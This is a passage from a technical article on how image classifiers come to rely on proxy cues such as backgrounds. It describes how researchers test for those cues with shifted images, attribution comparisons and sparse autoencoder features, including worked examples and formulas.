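| Missing tolerance | Change the suspected cue and leave the object alone | Accuracy still falls |

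Human scores are a useful comparison only if people and the network do the same task. Barbu and colleagues report that people score about 95% on ObjectNet. They asked seven annotators which objects were present in a scene, which Borji points out is a different task from naming one object at a glance. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) recommends marking every object in the ObjectNet pictures, so that a network that names the table under the labelled mug isn't counted wrong.

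The last row of the table is the direct test of whether a detector relies on a proxy. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rotated the background while keeping the object upright. The networks that were weakest on unusual poses lost some accuracy, which can't be due to poor tolerance to pose because the object hadn't moved. The strongest networks were unaffected. Replacing the background with plain grey hurt most networks but improved the strongest ones, for which the background seems to have been a distraction.

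Changing one factor at a time is difficult, even with computer graphics. The renderings in *Not all Views are Created Equal* show 8,200 household objects from 72 directions each, 5 degrees apart, but the camera height and lighting also vary. If a network's output jumps between two neighbouring pictures, the 5-degree change in direction may not be the cause.

Accuracy that holds up under a shift also doesn't show that a network isn't using a proxy, because the shift may have left the proxy intact. For example, the kennel detector in the table passes two of the four new tests.

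### What larger training sets have repaired, and what they have moved

More training data seems to reduce a network's dependence on the background. Ollikka and colleagues report that in Abbas and Deny's comparison of 37 networks, accuracy on odd poses generally rose with training set size, and the networks best at odd poses were the ones that a rotated background didn't disturb.

Odd poses have also become less of a problem. EfficientNet, which had trained on about 300 million extra pictures, failed on 14.5% of random rotations, whereas Inception-v3 had failed on about 97% of Alcorn and colleagues' poses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Alcorn and colleagues also varied the object's position and distance. The improvement is also uneven. Networks trained on rotated pictures did well on rotation in the plane of the picture but still did poorly on rotation in depth, and objects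 turned 90 degrees from their usual pose remained the hardest.

The amount of training data doesn't explain everything. The five classifiers in the comparison with people had trained on between about a million and 3.6 billion pictures, and the one with the most data scored 70.1% on rotated objects, only slightly above the average. All five were already among the best networks for odd poses, so this small group can't show much about the effect of the amount of data. Cooper and colleagues, who trained networks on restricted viewpoints, got consistent results when they halved the number of pictures. Showing the networks more objects from every side had helped.

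In other cases, extra data has helped a network mainly with the objects that the data contained. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with the misclassified poses of their 30 objects added to ImageNet. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects, which it had not seen in odd poses, the error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise the original 30 objects from all sides, and testing it only on them would have made the problem look solved.

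Any test whose pictures or objects may end up in training data could become in-distribution, and it would then no longer measure how a network copes with a shift. Li and colleagues describe growth in the variety of training data as a way of making everything in-distribution. To guard against this, Barbu and colleagues forbade anyone to train on ObjectNet and gave each picture a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove, so that a search of a training set could find copies. The 3D models in Ollikka and colleagues' test had no such protection.

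The vision-language models in that test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. To show that a current model can do what Gemini 1.5 Flash appeared to do, researchers would need to test it on newly made objects that have never appeared online.

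## Looking for proxies inside the network

Looking inside a network might reveal a proxy before a distribution shift exposes it. Researchers usually collect the images that activate a unit most, but these come from the same source as the training data, so the target and proxy appear in them together.

Suppose that in the collection where half the pictures show a dog, kennels appear in 95% of the dog pictures and 5% of the others. One unit detects dogs, another detects kennels, and an investigator looks at nine strong images for each. The dog unit's images all show dogs, and the chance that all nine also show kennels is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. The kennel unit's images all show kennels, and the chance that all nine also show dogs is the same, so nine pictures of dogs in kennels don't help the investigator tell the two units apart. A hundred images would probably include about five exceptions,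 but there would be none in the X-rays where every collapsed lung came with a drain. The same doubt arose about a curve detector whose top images included clocks.

Scoring the images automatically doesn't help. Filus and Pokuciński score a feature by how many other features its images share, reasoning that images with bird wings will usually also contain beaks and feathers. By that measure, a kennel feature would score well because its images share fur, snouts and paws.

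### Which layers learn a shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured where in a network a known proxy causes harm. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs from ten classes. The digit was random in the clean version of the data and matched the class in at least 15 of every 16 pictures in the skewed version. They also used pictures of birds on matching backgrounds and celebrity photographs in which hair colour was correlated with gender.

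They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained mixed networks, in which some blocks learned from clean pictures and the rest from skewed ones. They trained each mixed network alongside an ordinary one on matching batches, so only the skew differed. The error rates below are invented, and all are for clean test pictures.

| Early blocks learned from | Late blocks learned from | Error |
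|---|---|---|
| clean pictures | clean pictures | 10% |
| clean pictures | skewed pictures | 18% |
| skewed pictures | clean pictures | 14% |
| skewed pictures | skewed pictures | 30% |

The skew adds 20 points of error in total. Training the early blocks on clean pictures would avoid 12 of them (30 − 18), even if the late blocks still learned from skewed ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this contribution spurious feature encoding, because early blocks trained on skewed pictures make the proxy easy for later blocks to use. Those early blocks also add 4 points (14 − 10) when the late blocks learn from clean pictures. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this core feature forgetting, because the early blocks have lost information about the target.

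In networks pretrained on ImageNet, no single block accounted for the whole effect. Shallow layers mostly encoded the proxy, while deep layers mostly lost information about the target. The choice of data and architecture explained 87% of the variation in where the encoding occurred. These results suggest that inspecting one well-chosen layer may not be enough to find a proxy. The method also can't discover an unknown proxy, because the investigator must know what the proxy is to make the clean data.

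### Comparing attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of a picture by how much it influenced the network's answer. People usually inspect these maps one at a time, which fails if they can't see the proxy. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally can't do reliably.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced OSCAR, which compares maps over a whole dataset. It uses three networks:

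- the network under audit, which may have learned to diagnose a disease from data in which disease and sex go together
- a baseline that learned the same diagnosis from data balanced by sex
- a network that learned to predict sex.

The program divides every map into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over the test pictures. This gives one ranking per network. If the audited network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex network. Some resemblance may arise anyway, since all three networks may depend on the middle of the picture, so Achara and colleagues also compute partial correlations. In the standard form, with A for the audited network, S for the sex network and B for the baseline, this is

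$$r_{AS\cdot B} = \frac{r_{AS} - r_{AB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

Suppose the baseline's ranking correlates at 0.6 with the audited network's and at 0.5 with the sex network's. If the audited and sex networks correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72. If they correlate at 0.3, the partial correlation is 0, because their shared resemblance to the baseline explains all of the 0.3 correlation.

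Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations were stable across repeated training runs and changed with the strength of the association between proxy and label in the training data. They could also distinguish a proxy in one place from one spread over the picture.

OSCAR can therefore warn of a problem before the data shift, but only for an attribute that someone already suspects and has labelled. It also needs enough exceptions to build the balanced set, so it couldn't work on X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs always appear together. The maps show only where the evidence is, so if a drain lies across the collapsed lung, detectors of the two could produce similar maps. Achara and colleagues call their evidence correlational. Their more persuasive result is that weakening the implicated regions at test time narrowed the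 gap between the worst-served group and the others.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to look for missing curve detectors, produce a list of candidate features without anyone having to propose one first. They address polysemantic units, which arise because a network can represent more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions.

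A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations x by way of a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

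The first part of the loss penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises activity in z. A larger λ leaves fewer entries of z active. A common variant, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The entries of z are the features, and the columns of W_dec are their directions. People name each feature from the images that activate it, so the problem with top images applies here too. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sensibly treats the features as a source of hypotheses to test.

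Olson and colleagues checked whether features of DINOv2 match groups of ImageNet classes. For each feature, they found the narrowest heading in a dictionary of concepts that covers every class activating the feature, then computed the share of classes under that heading that activate it. If a heading has ten classes and eight activate the feature, the score is 0.8. Of 491,520 features, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the network's 61,440 original units. In the 36th of 40 layers, some features matched whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The method finds close matches that are absent among single units, although only about one feature in a thousand scored this high.

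The copy is also incomplete. In a study of CLIP discussed below, the autoencoder did not explain 22% of the variation in the activations, so a proxy in that remainder would be missing from the list.

### A cat feature that fires on raccoons

If the images that activate a "cat" feature include raccoons, the layer may represent the two animals alike, which would be a failure of specificity in the network. Or the layer may separate them while the autoencoder merges them, because one shared feature lowers its loss. Or the layer may fail to separate them but a later layer does so, and the network as a whole still distinguishes them.

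An investigator can separate these cases. If a simple classifier trained on the layer's original activations can tell cats from raccoons, the layer contains that information and the feature describes the layer badly. Training autoencoders with other sizes and penalties also helps. Gorton, for example, found that a feature for curves in two orientations shrank as the penalty rose. The network's final answers for raccoons show whether the confusion affects its behaviour.

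Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found real examples in CLIP. One group of features put angels with birds, probably because of their wings, and another put swimming pools with billiard tables. The pool group very likely reflects CLIP itself, which learned from captions that use the word "pool" for both. Other problems with how general and specific features activate together were similar across three quite different vision networks but varied with the type of autoencoder, so the autoencoders are the more likely cause.

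### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder can also make a tolerant detector look narrow. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one general feature, such as "dog", with several specific ones, such as features for individual breeds. Each one looks intolerant, though together they may cover every dog. This matters little if the investigator finds all the specific features.

Absorption is harder to notice because a general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a layer represents "animal" and "dog" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and every dog picture contains both. With one feature per direction, a dog picture activates both features at 1, and the penalty is 2λ. The autoencoder can instead learn one feature for "animal" and another that points halfway between the two directions. A dog picture then activates only the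 halfway feature, at √2, and the penalty is 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as accurate and the loss is lower, so training favours an "animal" feature that does not activate on dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and showed it first on artificial data. When the data had four independent features, an autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the autoencoder's feature for the general one did not activate wherever the specific one was present. They then examined a language model, Gemma 2 2B, where one autoencoder feature seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on "short", but a feature specific to that word did. The specific feature's direction was only a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the general feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied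 about as much of that information. Removing the "starts with S" component from it eliminated its effect on the model's spelling.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Sparser autoencoders also tended to have first-letter features that were usually right when active but missed many cases, while features in less sparse ones tended to catch more cases but be wrong more often. A feature's apparent balance between tolerance and specificity can therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's sparsity setting.

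Researchers have measured absorption mostly in language models, where they can check features against the known first letter of each word. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a version of this test, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still relies on it. Grandien and colleagues studied absorption in vision, applying six types of autoencoder to the image activations of CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. They used 500,000 images to identify which features are general versions of others, and another 500,000 to test how these pairs behave.

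For most of the autoencoders, a feature counted as general only if it was usually active whenever the specific one was. This rule tends to exclude the worst cases, since a feature that is always inactive for dogs would never count as the general version of "dog". The clearest finding is a milder form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. All the autoencoders that gave usable results showed this to some degree. So absorption does occur in vision models, but we know less about how often a feature is completely inactive on part of its target than we do for language models.

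### Changing features and testing on shifted pictures

Three groups have built classifiers from these features and tested them on unfamiliar pictures. Olson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features instead of the original activations. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.8% on photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of objects. A ResNet did worse on every test. Evidently, rewriting activations as sparse features doesn't remove proxies by itself.

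Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried to stop fine-tuning from damaging a network. They trained an autoencoder on CLIP as released, then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with this added penalty:

$$\lambda_1\lVert \Delta r - W_{dec}\,\Delta s\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k\ \text{inactive before}} |s_k|$$

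Here Δr is the change in CLIP's activations for a picture, Δs is the change in its p features, and s_k is the new activation of feature k. The first term discourages changes that the features can't express, and the second discourages activating features that were inactive for that picture before fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on four shifted versions of it.

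| Training | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Penalty on any change in the activations | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Penalty based on features | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of the gain on shifted pictures comes from a penalty that keeps the activations close to their original values, which needs no autoencoder. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves only marginally on this simple penalty, though the improvement was larger on pictures from camera traps. Their method also doesn't distinguish proxies from targets. If CLIP already had an active kennel feature for a picture, fine-tuning could strengthen that feature without incurring the penalty for adding a new one.

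In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) removed features that helped identify the scanner before training a classifier to predict, from images of prostate tissue, whether the cancer would return within five years. An autoencoder turned each patch's 768 activations into 3,840 features, which they averaged over the image. Using images of the same tissue from two scanners, they trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart and ranked the features by their weight in it. They then set the top-ranked features to zero and trained the relapse classifier on images from one scanner.

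They tested it on four sets prepared or scanned by other methods. The scores are AUROC percentages, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient who relapsed above a random patient who didn't, so guessing gives 50.

| Unseen set | Original activations | All features | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 65.4 | 65.5 | 67.7 |
| Thin | 60.5 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thick | 58.2 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
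| Long | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 |
| Average | 61.4 | 60.9 | 62.2 |

Removing features helped on three sets, but on the thin set the result stayed below that of the original activations. The average gain over those activations is less than one point. It also required removing 91% of the features, so part of the benefit may come from having a simpler classifier. Witte and colleagues compared their choice with random removal, but on a measure of how the images cluster. Random removal had little effect on that measure until they removed about a thousand features.

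Removing 256 features worked best on the two familiar scanners, but it scored 61.0 on the unseen sets, slightly below the original activations. Someone without shifted images would have had no way to know that removing 3,500 was better. The experiment also isn't quite a test of proxies. All the relapse classifier's training images came from one scanner, so the scanner couldn't predict relapse. The removed features probably did harm by changing when the equipment changed, which is a failure of tolerance.

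### What would confirm a proxy

A drop in accuracy after deleting a feature doesn't show whether the feature represents the object or a proxy for it. Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on autoencoder features and deleted the ones with the largest weights for a class. Accuracy on that class fell, and it fell further for autoencoders with more coherent features. But deleting the kennel feature from a classifier that relies on kennels to recognise dogs would also make it worse at recognising dogs in kennels.

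Stronger evidence comes from predicting how deleting a feature will change the network's response to pictures that contain only the target or only the proxy. The table shows how the "dog" score should change under three hypotheses about the feature.

| Hypothesis | Dog in a kennel | Dog on a beach | Empty kennel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennel feature, used as a proxy | falls | same | falls |
| Dog feature | falls | falls | same |
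| Kennel feature, not used for "dog" | same | same | same |

Ordinary test pictures mostly fill the first column, where a proxy and a real dog feature give the same result. The other two columns require shifted pictures. An investigator who knows which feature to test may need only a few dozen, and can make them with an image editor. Deleting random features of similar strength provides a control, since any large change to the activations may lower the score.

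If the score stays the same everywhere, absorption could also be the reason. A feature for "dog behind wire mesh" may contain part of the kennel direction and still supply that part after the kennel feature is deleted. The investigator should also remove the kennel direction from the other features that contain it, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", before concluding that the network doesn't use kennels.
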